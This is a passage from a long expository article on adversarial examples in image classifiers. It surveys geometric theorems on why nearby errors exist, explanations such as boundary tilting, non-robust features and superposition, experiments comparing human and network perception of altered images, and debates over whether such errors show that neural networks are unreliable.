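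The limit does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and the group trained one. They used a simple network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, which suits this problem. When they trained it on a million points, the boundary was in the wrong place along 325 of the 500 axes. It was right along every axis when they used fresh points throughout training, about 50 million in all. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that also gives a robust classifier for the spheres. Having many dimensions therefore forces errors close to every point only when the classifier also has a small error rate.

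In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) replaced the spheres with artificial pictures. They assumed that a smooth generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, so a small change to the numbers changes the image only slightly. From this they derived an upper limit on the robustness of any classifier. They also proved that some changes fool several accurate classifiers at once, which fits the way errors transfer between real networks.

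An example using the isoperimetric inequality shows the reasoning. Suppose that the generator's random numbers follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and that a classifier gives each of two labels to half of the images. Then for at least nine tenths of the images with either label, moving the random numbers a distance of at most 1.64 can change the label. If the generator never magnifies a distance more than L times, the image changes by at most 1.64L. This limit is tight only if L is small. A generator that goes from clear cats to clear dogs within a short step must have a large L, so the argument is weakest for well-separated classes.

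A third theorem applies even to a classifier that never makes a mistake on unaltered images. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues treated the input space as a cube with sides of length 1. They assumed that the images of a class are spread out, with a probability density that never exceeds some number U. (U is 1 if the class fills the cube evenly.) They also assumed that the classifier gives the label to less than half of the cube. An image from the class then either has a wrong label already or has one within a straight-line distance ε, with a probability of at least

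1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

If U is 1, this probability is about 85% for a distance of 0.5 and 99.3% for a distance of 1. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, although the cube becomes much larger as that number grows. Two random images with 150,528 values are about 158 apart, so a distance of 1 is tiny by comparison.

### Why the theorems do not settle the matter for photographs

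Photographs of one kind of thing do not fill the cube evenly. If they all lie within a share v of its volume, then U is at least 1/v, which can be enormous. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated this share for three collections. The first shows vegetable seeds and the second shows dishes of food. The third contains pictures from ten image generators, and the network has to name the generator. For each class they fitted a box around its images, lined up with the directions in which the images vary most, and wrote the volume as

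exp(−λn).

For seed pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, λ averaged 0.80, which corresponds to the volume of a box with sides of 0.45. At 96 by 96 pixels, λ was 2.91, which corresponds to sides of about 0.05. The classes therefore take up a smaller share of the cube as pictures become more detailed.

Even with the lower figure, the theorem is useless for these images. With λ = 0.80 and 3,072 values, U is at least exp(2,458), a number with more than a thousand digits. The formula then gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 28, but two random images of that size are only about 23 apart.

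The boxes are rough estimates and may leave out many pictures that belong to the class, because the group needed at least 30,000 images per class and made most of them by flipping, rotating, cropping and compressing a few hundred originals. But the estimates would have to be badly wrong for the theorem to guarantee any errors within a distance of 1 for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. The sides of the box would have to average more than 0.998, and the estimate is 0.45.

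None of this proves that a robust classifier exists. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues build on 2023 work by Pal, Sulam and Vidal, who showed that such a classifier is possible only if at least one class is concentrated in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added. The classes must also be far enough apart, because two small regions can lie side by side. That distance is very hard to measure for real images because it depends on every possible picture in a class, not only those that someone has taken.

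Turnbull and Čevora (2023), in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, argue that such errors are unavoidable for a simpler reason. Any classifier with more than one label has a boundary, and some images must lie right beside it. They note that people also hesitate over pictures that could show either a dog or a muffin. The argument is sound, but it concerns a few borderline images, whereas the panda was a clear photograph. They also expect the problem to shrink as image resolution increases.

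### Larger pictures and errors aimed at a chosen label

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the effect of resolution by shrinking the same images to several sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks, combining four designs with four kinds of training or defence, and gave each network images of only one size. For each network, they measured how large a change was needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly.

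The table covers the most robust network for each collection and size. It shows the group's mean squared changes converted to brightness steps (out of 255) and to straight-line distances.

| Collection | Typical change per value, 64 × 64 | Same, 400 × 400 | Straight-line distance, 64 × 64 | Same, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 steps | 1.7 steps | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps | 2.0 | 5.2 |
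| Generated pictures | 2.2 steps | 0.5 steps | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Larger pictures needed a smaller change to each value, contrary to what Turnbull and Čevora expected. The straight-line distance to the boundary was slightly greater, but the attack could spread the change over 39 times as many values.

If the straight-line distance had stayed the same at every image size, the mean squared change per value would have fallen by a factor of 39. If each network had responded only to the coarse picture that all the sizes share, the change per value would not have fallen at all, because an attacker could have enlarged the alteration along with the picture. It actually fell by a factor of 15 for seeds, 6 for food and 22 for generated pictures. Extra dimensions therefore make networks easier to fool, though by less than a constant distance would imply. The group leaves open whether the cause is the geometry,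 the images or the design of the networks.

An attacker may also want a particular wrong label, such as "rifle" for a turtle. The group extended the theorem about the cube to this case. If every label covers at least a share V of the cube, then reaching a chosen label instead of any wrong one requires an extra distance of roughly

√(ln(1/V) / π)

at most. For a label that covers a thousandth of the cube this is 1.48, whatever the number of dimensions. The result needs the same assumption that classes are spread out, and it needs each label to keep its share of the cube as pictures grow. The group considers the second assumption reasonable for an accurate classifier. But accuracy on photographs places almost no constraint on the labels in the rest of the cube, so a network could be accurate and still give some labels hardly any room.

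The measurements are more informative than the theorem here. At 64 by 64 pixels, giving an image a chosen wrong label required about 1.9 times the straight-line distance needed to give it any wrong label at all, averaged over the possible targets. At 400 by 400 pixels, the ratio was 1.5 for seeds, 1.6 for food and 2.0 for generated pictures. Even the hardest target required only about two and a half times the distance. Almost any wrong label is therefore within reach, not just the one that most resembles the picture.

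### Boundaries that tilt

The arguments so far explain how rare errors can lie close to most images, but not how training puts the boundary there. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed such errors to the way small aligned changes add up in a nearly linear network. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin objected that although an aligned change can shift a score a hundred times as far in a picture with a hundred times as many values, the picture's own contribution to the score may also grow a hundredfold, so the change need not matter more. They found that enlarging pictures of digits made a linear classifier no easier to fool.

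They proposed instead that the boundary tilts until it lies close to the images. A made-up example with two measurements shows how this can happen without lowering the test score. Suppose that x₁ is 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, while x₂ is almost exactly 0 for both. A classifier that chooses "cat" whenever

x₁ + k·x₂ > 0

labels all of them correctly, whatever the number k is. The distance from a typical cat to the boundary is 1/√(1 + k²). It is 1 if k is 0, but only about 0.1 if k is 10. The images hardly vary in the second direction, so they give training little reason to keep k small, and a network may raise it to exploit tiny accidental differences among the training images. On this account, adversarial examples are a form of overfitting, which means learning accidents of the training set.

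The experiment with the two spheres partly supports this idea, because more training data straightened the misplaced boundary. But tilting should produce errors mainly in directions where real data do not vary, and Gilmer and colleagues found errors close to most points even when they searched only on the spheres, where all the data lie.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2019), Stutz, Hein and Schiele looked for both kinds of error, using letters and other images whose natural variation they could model. Ordinary adversarial examples lay outside the region of natural images, as the tilting account predicts, but a search confined to that region also found errors. Training on more images made the errors inside the region rarer but did little to reduce those outside it, which overfitting was supposed to explain.

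The results for larger pictures also complicate the objection to linearity. Unlike the linear classifier for digits, the deep networks of 2026 became easier to fool as resolution increased, possibly because enlarging a digit adds no detail, whereas a sharper photograph contains fine patterns that a network can learn to use.

### Useful patterns that people do not notice

Such patterns are central to the explanation Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that photographs contain many non-robust features, faint patterns that do help predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. Training reinforces these patterns just as it reinforces shortcuts, and does not favour the ones that people can see.

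Their main experiment tested this with training images that look wrongly labelled:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They altered each training image slightly so that this network gave it a randomly chosen label. A picture of a dog might become a "cat", though to people it still showed a dog.
3. They attached the new label to the altered picture, so the dog now counted as a cat.
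4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The second network scored about 63%. If the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the second should have learned nothing useful and scored about 10%, the rate for guessing among ten labels. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

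In a stricter version of the experiment, the visible content of the images could not help the network. The group gave every class the next label on the list instead of choosing labels at random, so all dogs received the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible dog would then mislabel every ordinary dog in the test. The new network still labelled about 44% of the test photographs correctly.

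This account explains transfer well, because networks trained separately would learn many of the same useful patterns. It also explains why adversarial training used to reduce accuracy on ordinary images so much, since a robust network cannot use some of the patterns that work. This loss of accuracy has since become much smaller on CIFAR-10, so larger networks with more training images can evidently learn other patterns to replace most of those they cannot use.

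This account does not cover every adversarial example. In the reply *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran constructed alterations that fooled one network, but a new network trained on the altered images learned almost nothing about real photographs. Some errors are therefore specific to a single network. The account also doesn't explain why a change to a faint pattern should outweigh the visible dog, so a geometric explanation is still needed. A natural answer is that a network adds up a very large number of faint patterns, as in the linear calculation for the panda.

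### Features that share directions

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes a newer explanation, which starts from evidence that networks represent more features than they have units. The features' directions can't all be fully separate, so they overlap slightly. This arrangement, called superposition, works well as long as only a few features are active in any one picture.

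Suppose that the direction for "fur" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 400 unrelated features. Raising a single one of these by 0.1 adds only 0.005 to the signal for fur. Raising all 400 by 0.1 adds 2, which could be as strong as the signal from a real animal. No ordinary photograph would contain that combination of faint features, but an attack that follows the gradient would find it. (The numbers are invented.)

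Gorton and Lewis found that small artificial networks with less overlap were more robust, and that adversarial training reduced the overlap. In ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, they tested only the effect of adversarial training, which again reduced the overlap. This is weaker evidence, because adversarial training changes many things about a network and the smaller overlap could be a side effect. The proposal does fit the finding that single units in CLIP often respond to several unrelated things.

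Superposition and non-robust features could both contribute to the same error, because the first concerns how a network stores patterns and the second concerns which patterns it learns. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a network with room for every feature. Such a network should be robust even after ordinary training if superposition is the main cause, but it should still learn non-robust features and remain easy to fool if those features are the main cause.

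### Measuring the boundary directly

Paiton and colleagues tested several of these ideas by measuring where boundaries lie. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they found the shortest change that gave the image a wrong label. They then searched for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, then for one at right angles to both, and continued until they had 50 directions.

The table shows the networks' accuracy on images changed along the first, fifth and tenth of these directions. On unaltered images, the ordinary network was 95.25% accurate and the adversarially trained one 90.83%.

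| Direction | Ordinary network, change of 0.1 | Ordinary network, change of 0.25 | Adversarially trained network, change of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51.4% | 1.9% | 65.4% |
| Fifth | 79.1% | 7.6% | 87.2% |
| Tenth | 83.8% | 10.5% | 87.2% |

A change of 0.5 in any one of the first ten directions was enough to fool the ordinary network on every image. The distance to the boundary grew quickly over the first few directions and slowly after that. The changes needed to fool the ordinary network were still hard to see in the fiftieth direction.

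The group also measured the distance to the boundary along random combinations of the directions. This distance mostly varied smoothly, although in some images the boundary was much further away between two of the directions than along either. This is strong evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' idea that adversarial examples occupy tiny isolated pockets. It also counts against a later suggestion that sharp spikes in the boundary cause them.

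A single flat boundary could not produce these results, because a direction at right angles to the shortest route would run parallel to the boundary and never cross it. The boundary must therefore curve, or an image must have boundaries with several labels around it. Paiton and colleagues found both. This doesn't contradict the estimate by Ford and colleagues, which concerns only the distance to the nearest error, but it means that their flat boundary describes a small part of the image's surroundings.

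To measure curvature, the group replaced the function max(0, x) with a smooth one, because max(0, x) has a sharp corner where curvature has no clear meaning. Boundaries between a photograph and its altered copy curved more than boundaries between two photographs, and adversarial training made both flatter. The network with flatter boundaries was therefore harder to fool, which counts somewhat against the view that networks fail because they are too linear. This evidence is not decisive, since a network can have a flat boundary even if its scores change in a complicated way on either side.

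Training method affected distances and curvature much more than network design did. Two ordinarily trained networks of different sizes, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16, gave very similar results, while adversarial training changed both measurements considerably. This makes it unlikely that nearby errors come from a flaw in one design. But both networks belong to the same family, so the comparison provides little evidence about transformers.

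These measurements have two other limits. The group left out random combinations that reached a boundary only after some pixel value had gone outside its permitted range. For the ordinary network, this could exclude more than half of the combinations, so the average distances may be too short. The results for digits were also less striking. For more than 95% of the MNIST images, the search found fewer than 30 directions, and the boundaries were much further away.

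### Which errors the geometry explains

The theories above all concern images close to a boundary, but only some of the errors in the earlier cases involve such images. One way to sort the errors is by how far the mislabelled image is from one that the network labels correctly, and by what would have prevented the error.

| Error | Distance from a correctly labelled image | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
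| Panda labelled a gibbon | Very small | Nearby boundaries, and faint patterns that the network uses |
| Static labelled a cheetah | Large from any photograph, often small from other static | Labels that spread far beyond the training images |
| Turtle labelled a rifle, altered signs | Moderate to large | Many directions that lead to a wrong label |
| Bus in an unusual pose | Large | Few or no similar training images |
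| Cat labelled an elephant, apple labelled an iPod | Large | Choice of cue |
| Crisp packet labelled a gun | Unknown | An ambiguous picture, among billions of others |

The geometric explanation applies most directly to the panda example. Adversarial training, which moves the decision boundary away from the training images, has been the most effective remedy against changes that people can't see.

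How easily static can be mislabeled depends less on its distance from a photograph than on the size of the region that a label covers. These regions, which Salvatore and colleagues call perceptual manifolds, extend in nearly every direction, so a slight change to almost any static can produce a confident "cat". Hein and colleagues greatly reduced such confidence by including noise in the training, which suggests that much of the problem comes from training on only a small part of the input space.

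The turtle needed a visible change that worked from many angles. If only one direction led to a wrong label, a pattern would be unlikely to keep working as distance and light changed. The measurements of Paiton and colleagues suggest that an attacker has at least dozens of directions to choose from, which makes a pattern that works in many views easier to find. If a large sticker covers a twentieth of a 224 by 224 picture and typically changes each value there by 0.4, the altered picture is about 35 away from the original, far beyond the nearest boundary. The sticker's success therefore depends more on how strongly the network responds to it than on how close the boundary is.

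Images of objects in unusual poses are even further away. Turning a bus on its side changes pixels throughout the picture, and the result may be as far from the upright bus as one photograph is from another. Moving the boundary back by 0.5 or even 5 would make no difference. Consistent with this, adversarial training did not raise accuracy on the natural adversarial examples of Hendrycks and colleagues.

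The cat with an elephant's skin is also far from the original cat, and the network's error changed when Geirhos and colleagues changed the training images. Yet this case has something in common with the panda if Ilyas and colleagues are right that non-robust features, like shortcuts, are useful because they predict the label in the training data. The difference is that people can see an elephant's skin or a paper label and understand how it misled the network.

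The geometric explanation fits the crisp packet case least well. Nobody altered the picture, and some people misread it too. The picture's distance from a boundary is unknown, but someone with access to the software could estimate it by shifting or slightly brightening the picture and checking whether the label changes. If it does, combining several frames before sending an alert might have prevented this false alert. If it doesn't, the software would need more training pictures of hands holding harmless objects.

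## Whether people see what the networks see

Omnilert's reviewers made the same mistake about the crisp packet as its software. Most of the other errors seem damning because people don't appear to make them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) noted in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that nobody had thoroughly tested whether people make such errors, and in an experiment they showed people altered pictures for about a sixteenth of a second.

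### A glimpse of an altered picture

The pictures showed cats, dogs, spiders, snakes, broccoli or cabbages. The researchers used ten networks to calculate changes that would make all ten label a cat as a dog, a spider as a snake and so on. They also blurred the networks' input towards the edges, because human vision is less sharp away from the centre of gaze. The changes reached 32 of the 255 brightness steps, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. People could see the changes, but with enough time they generally still recognised the original animal or vegetable.

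Each of the 38 participants saw a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten flashes of black and white noise. They then had about two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

Any added pattern can make a picture harder to recognise, so the group also showed pictures with the same change turned upside down. The flipped change is equally strong but no longer fits the picture. Two networks that weren't used to design the changes gave the intended wrong label to between 57% and 89% of the pictures with the original change, but to at most 1.5% of those with the flipped one.

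People erred in the same direction, but much less often. Most people did more than one of the three tasks, so the study produced 91 sets of answers. In 61 of these, accuracy was lower with the original change than with the inverted one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives an effect size for an experiment with the same design and group sizes. The original change raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Cohen's d, the difference divided by the typical variation between participants, was 0.66.

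In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". In all three tasks, more than half of their choices matched the label that the image had been altered towards. Poor picture quality can't explain this, because it would favour neither label.

When Veerabadran's group gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they still mislabelled 13.5% of the altered pictures, compared with 8.9% of those with the inverted change. The researchers accept that the original change may hide parts of the picture that people need, which may explain some of the extra errors in the main test.

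### Two nearly identical pictures and no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness steps, and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The table shows how far their choices moved from 50% towards the version the networks favoured.

| The two versions | Participants | Shift from 50% (95% confidence interval) |
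|---|---|---|
| A cat altered to look more like a cat to networks, and one altered to look less like a cat | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object with the change mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object altered towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The last test is the most convincing because people saw the same pair of pictures whether they were asked about cats or trucks, and their answers changed with the question. They therefore weren't just picking the sharper or less damaged picture. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

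With changes of only two steps, people in this test agreed with the networks 52% of the time. Cohen's d in the three tests was about 0.2. A network that the researchers had not used to design the changes agreed 85.3% of the time. A bias of two points is easy to miss because the standard error of a percentage near 50% is 50/√n points, so it takes about 2,500 choices to reduce it to one point.

The 52% could arise without anyone mistaking a vase for a cat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an altered vase gives a viewer an impression of "vase" with strength 10 and of "cat" with strength 0.1. Someone who has to name the object will say "vase" every time. But when two versions of the vase appear side by side, the strong impression is the same for both and can't guide the choice, so the faint one has some influence. In a network, the same change might raise the score for "cat" from 0 to 15,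 well above the score for "vase", and the network would then label the picture a cat. Consistent with this, people made few errors when naming a single altered picture, even after changes of 16 steps.

A simple model of such choices gives a rough idea of the gap. If a signal of strength s competes with random variation of typical size σ, the share of choices that follow the signal is

Φ(s/σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. A share of 52% requires s/σ to be about 0.05, and 85.3% requires about 1.05. Relative to the noise, the signal was therefore about 20 times weaker in people. Some of that noise was inattention, so the difference in vision alone may be smaller.

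The researchers also compared changes designed on a convolutional network with changes designed on a transformer. When 396 people saw one of each, they judged the transformer's version more like the target about 60% of the time. The transformer's changes followed the edges of objects more closely. Transformers resemble the brain's visual system less than convolutional networks do, so a similar structure can't be the main reason people and networks respond to the same changes. Veerabadran and colleagues think both respond to subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

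### Guessing the label of a fooling image

Fooling images, which networks label with confidence, look meaningless but may have some meaning to people. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) recruited 200 people for each of seven experiments and 400 for an eighth, and set no time limit. In most of the experiments, people guessed which label a network had given. With two labels to choose from, they matched the network on 74% of the patterns produced by Nguyen and colleagues. With 48 labels, 88% of people matched it more often than chance would predict.

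Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the 88% is a count of people and gives little information about how often they agreed with the network. Someone guessing at random among 48 labels for 48 images will match the network once on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, along with half of the people with exactly one. By this measure, about 45% of people guessing at random would agree with the network. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched it on even half of the images.

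The table gives the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated. The last column corrects for guessing with the formula (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. The formula assumes that people either recognise what the network responded to or guess blindly.

| Images | Choice offered | People | Agreement | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
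| Regular patterns | The network's label or a random one | 185 | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Regular patterns | The network's first or second choice | 181 | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| Regular patterns | 48 labels, guessing the network's | 161 | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Regular patterns | 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 174 | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Static | Eight images for one label | 167 | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
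| Altered digits | The nine other digits | 164 | 16.0% | 11.1% | 6% |
| Photographs with noise in one corner | Two labels | 195 | 73.5% | 50% | 47% |
| 3D objects with altered surfaces | Two labels | 368 | 59.6% | 50% | 19% |

People often agree with the network when given two labels, partly because one obvious feature is often enough to rule out the wrong label. A round golden blob, for example, looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. To test this, Dujmović and colleagues showed 200 people ten of the patterns with four labels each. Half of the participants chose among labels for objects that share the pattern's obvious feature. For a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", the choices were volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp, all of which could contain such a curve. The other half chose between the network's label and random alternatives. Average agreement with the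 network was 28.5% with the similar labels (Cohen's d 0.30) and 49.8% with the random ones (d 1.54), while chance was 25%.

The researchers picked difficult rival labels, but this was fair because the network had the same labels available. People could narrow the pattern down to things with an orange curve, while the network chose one of those things with more than 99% confidence.

Agreement also depended on which images were used. For the same ten labels, people did much better than chance on the patterns that others had judged most like the object, and worse than chance on those judged least like it. The network was equally confident about both sets. When Dujmović and colleagues generated new static and asked people which of three images matched a label, agreement was no better than chance.

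Zhou and Firestone partly defend the networks. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one, but an ordinary classifier cannot make this distinction.

They also doubt that anyone could find a gibbon in the altered panda. They think the change may be too small for people to see, and a screen may not even display it. If so, the panda reveals little about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail after changes that are easy to see, such as a new colour or pose, and that people notice these changes but ignore them when naming the object.

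### Changes that do alter what people see

Ordinary networks may be poor guides to what would fool a person. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) also used adversarially trained networks to design changes to images. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose one of nine kinds of animal, such as dog, crab or insect.

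In the main tests, the straight-line distance between the original and changed images was up to 30, less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. Spread evenly over a picture, a change of 30 would shift each pixel's color values by about 20 brightness steps. Changes of that size had little effect on people when they were designed on an ordinary network, but with changes from a robust network, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

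Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, did not make people choose that animal. Random changes of the same size did not affect people's judgements either, according to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, which cites the study's supplementary material. The direction of the change therefore matters for people, as it does for networks. Results were similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the effect doesn't depend on a very short glimpse.

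Gaziv and colleagues conclude that "wormholes" connect very different categories in human vision. It took image changes about twice as large to lower people's accuracy as to lower a robust network's by the same amount. The gap between people and ordinary networks is far larger.

But the participants may not have been wrong. If a change draws a faint crab into a dog's fur, "crab" may be a reasonable description of the new picture. The same can't be said of the altered panda, whose values changed by about one brightness step instead of 20. Elsayed's group could argue that it had fooled people, because people with unlimited time generally gave the same pictures their original label, but Gaziv's group tested viewing times only up to 0.8 seconds. Its experiment is stronger evidence that people and robust networks draw some boundaries between categories in similar places than that people are as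 easily fooled as ordinary networks.

### Pictures that a network treats as the same

Networks also make errors that are the reverse of adversarial examples. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for pictures that a network treats as equivalent to a photograph but that look different to people.

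Researchers gave a network a photograph and recorded the outputs of one layer. Then they started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until that layer gave almost the same outputs. Later layers depend only on that layer's outputs, so they also respond as they did to the photograph, and the network assigns the same label. The researchers call the result a model metamer. In research on human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same yellow.

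The group tested ten networks in two experiments, with 22 and 21 participants. Each person saw a picture followed by a noise pattern, then clicked on one of 16 icons. Recognition fell as the researchers matched the pictures to later layers of the networks. For the last layers, it was close to chance (about 6%), and many of the pictures looked like noise.

Fort and Whitaker had shown with CLIP that the search method can determine whether such a picture looks like noise or like a volcano. Feather and colleagues tried several search methods, and people had trouble recognising the pictures from all of them. Changes to training or design made the pictures easier to recognise, but for every network they remained much harder to recognise than photographs.

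Other networks also had trouble with the same pictures, and their success at recognising one network's metamers was a good predictor of people's success. Each network therefore seems to ignore some differences that people and other networks detect. Adversarial examples made for one network, by contrast, often fool others too, so the two kinds of error probably have partly different causes.

### Whether people and networks miss the same pictures

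Similar accuracy doesn't mean that people and networks make the same mistakes. Suppose that a person and a network each mislabel 100 of 1,000 photographs. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 10 photographs will fool both, and the two will be both right or both wrong on 82% of the set. Researchers can correct for this expected overlap with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

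If both misclassify the same 40 photographs, the observed agreement is 88% and κ is (0.88 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.33. A value of 1 would mean identical sets of mistakes, and 0 would mean no more overlap than expected by chance.

CLIP lost accuracy in much the same pattern as people when Burgert and colleagues removed shape, texture or colour from images, but those averages don't show whether CLIP and people failed on the same pictures. In a review of earlier work, Veerabadran and colleagues note that the best networks now handle some kinds of image noise better than people do, yet still make systematically different errors. Transformers' errors are more like people's than convolutional networks' errors are.

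People also tend to disagree with networks about fooling images. Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks confidently gave the same label. When 100 people chose among four similar labels for each image, they agreed with the networks less often than chance, but agreed more with one another. It is useful for people and networks to make different mistakes, because a person checking a network's labels can catch only the errors they wouldn't make themselves.

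### A long look and a single pass

The usual comparison between people and networks favors people. A person can study the panda for a minute and move their eyes around it, whereas an ordinary classifier processes the picture once, from the first layer to the last. According to Elsayed and colleagues, the visual part of the brain has many times more feedback connections than forward ones. They showed people images only briefly, to leave little time for feedback, which makes the brain's processing more like a single pass.

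They offer two explanations for why people with more time recognised the pictures. Feedback may correct the first impression, in which case networks with feedback should be more robust. Or people may remain vulnerable to other changes that networks without feedback can't help to find. Time can't fully explain the difference between people and networks, because even after 63 milliseconds people made far fewer errors than the test networks did. Veerabadran and colleagues add that most image classifiers learn a single task from still photographs, while people learn from a moving, three-dimensional world and use their eyes for many purposes.

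The way researchers search for errors also favors people. An attack on a network can follow that network's gradient, but nobody can calculate the gradient of a human brain. Every altered picture in these experiments was found by searching on networks and had to transfer to people. In the 2013 tests on digits, the smallest changes rarely transferred between networks trained on different images, so a network tested only with pictures designed on the other would have seemed almost immune. People's measured resistance, like a network's robust accuracy, is therefore an upper limit that better attacks could lower. The 85.3% for a network in the paired test is a fairer comparison, since those changes also had to transfer.

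The theorem that Ford and colleagues used applies to any classifier, including a person whose answer depends only on the picture. Random noise with a length of 30 has a standard deviation of about 0.077 per value in a 224 by 224 picture. If someone mislabelled just one in a million of these noisy pictures, at least half of them would have a wrong label within a distance of

4.75 × 0.077 ≈ 0.37.

Spread evenly, that is a quarter of a brightness step per value, far too little to see. No experiment could measure such a low error rate in people, because they accidentally press the wrong button much more often. People may therefore have invisible adversarial examples of their own that nobody knows how to find.

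## What the failures show about simplicity and reliability

If people may have undiscovered adversarial examples too, the existence of such errors can't prove that a system is badly made. Connectionists have praised neural networks as simple and tolerant of damage, while their critics treat the misclassified panda and turtle as evidence of the opposite. The two sides disagree about some facts, but they also use "simple" and "reliable" in several different ways.

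### Three meanings of each word

| Property | Meaning for an image classifier |
|---|---|
| Simple parts | Every unit does much the same elementary sum |
| Simple features | The patterns that decide the label are easy to detect |
| Predictable behaviour | A person with a short description of the classifier can tell how it will label a new image |
| Average reliability | It correctly labels most images of the kind it will meet |
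| Worst-case reliability | It correctly labels every image within a stated range |
| Foreseeable errors | People know beforehand in which conditions it will fail |

A system can be simple, predictable or reliable without being all three. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can tell from them how a game will end. A smoke alarm often goes off when someone burns toast, yet people cope because they know why. An image classifier may be right far more often than the alarm, but few people would have expected it to label a dragonfly "banana".

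Even a very simple classifier can fail badly in the worst case. Suppose each image has 10,000 values that vary independently, each along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of each value is 0.02 in pictures of cats and −0.02 in pictures of dogs. A classifier adds up the values and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. For cats, the total has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so the answer is right about 97.7% of the time. If cats and dogs are equally common, no classifier can be right more often.

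Lowering every value by 0.04, a twenty-fifth of its ordinary variation, moves the average total for cats to −200, and the classifier then mislabels 97.7% of them. Its average reliability is high, but its worst-case reliability is close to zero. Because it has only one unit and one feature, anyone with a calculator can predict all its answers, including the errors.

### The argument from bizarre errors

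Critics rarely write out the argument in full, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Neural networks that label ordinary photographs accurately also make errors that no person would make.
2. A system that recognised objects by what makes them those objects would not make such errors.
3. So these networks respond to cues that merely accompany the labels in their training data.
4. A system that responds to such cues is unreliable.
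5. The errors come from something that all connectionist systems share.
6. So connectionist systems are unreliable, and their simplicity is an illusion.

The opening premise is that the networks are accurate on ordinary photographs, so the conclusion can't be that they are unreliable on average. It can be that they are unreliable in the worst case, but a single successful attack is enough to show this, without any theory of how the networks recognise objects. The premises about cues matter more to whether errors can be foreseen. If a network depends on unidentified cues, nobody knows where relying on them will cause errors.

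The errors also don't show that the simplicity is entirely an illusion. Each unit still does an elementary sum, whatever label the network produces. Shortcuts such as recognising a tench by the fingers holding it even suggest that the learned features are too simple. The errors cast serious doubt only on whether networks behave predictably, whereas the original connectionist claim was about simple parts and a general learning procedure.

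### The critics' case

In *Deep Learning* (2018), a list of ten concerns about such networks, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that they work well as approximations but that people can't fully trust their answers. He cited a remark by Peter Norvig of Google that machine learning trades a kind of simplicity for serious difficulties with robustness, compared with classical programming, where it is easier to follow how a program works and to find its faults. Marcus also cited the researcher Léon Bottou's comparison with aircraft engines. An engine's designer builds it from simpler systems whose performance engineers can guarantee, but machine learning offers no comparable guarantees, however simple a network's units are.

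Marcus traces many of the failures to the difference between interpolation (filling the gaps between known examples) and extrapolation (going beyond them). In experiments from 1997, he trained small networks to return whatever number he gave them, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks then handled some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd number, for example returning 14 for 15.

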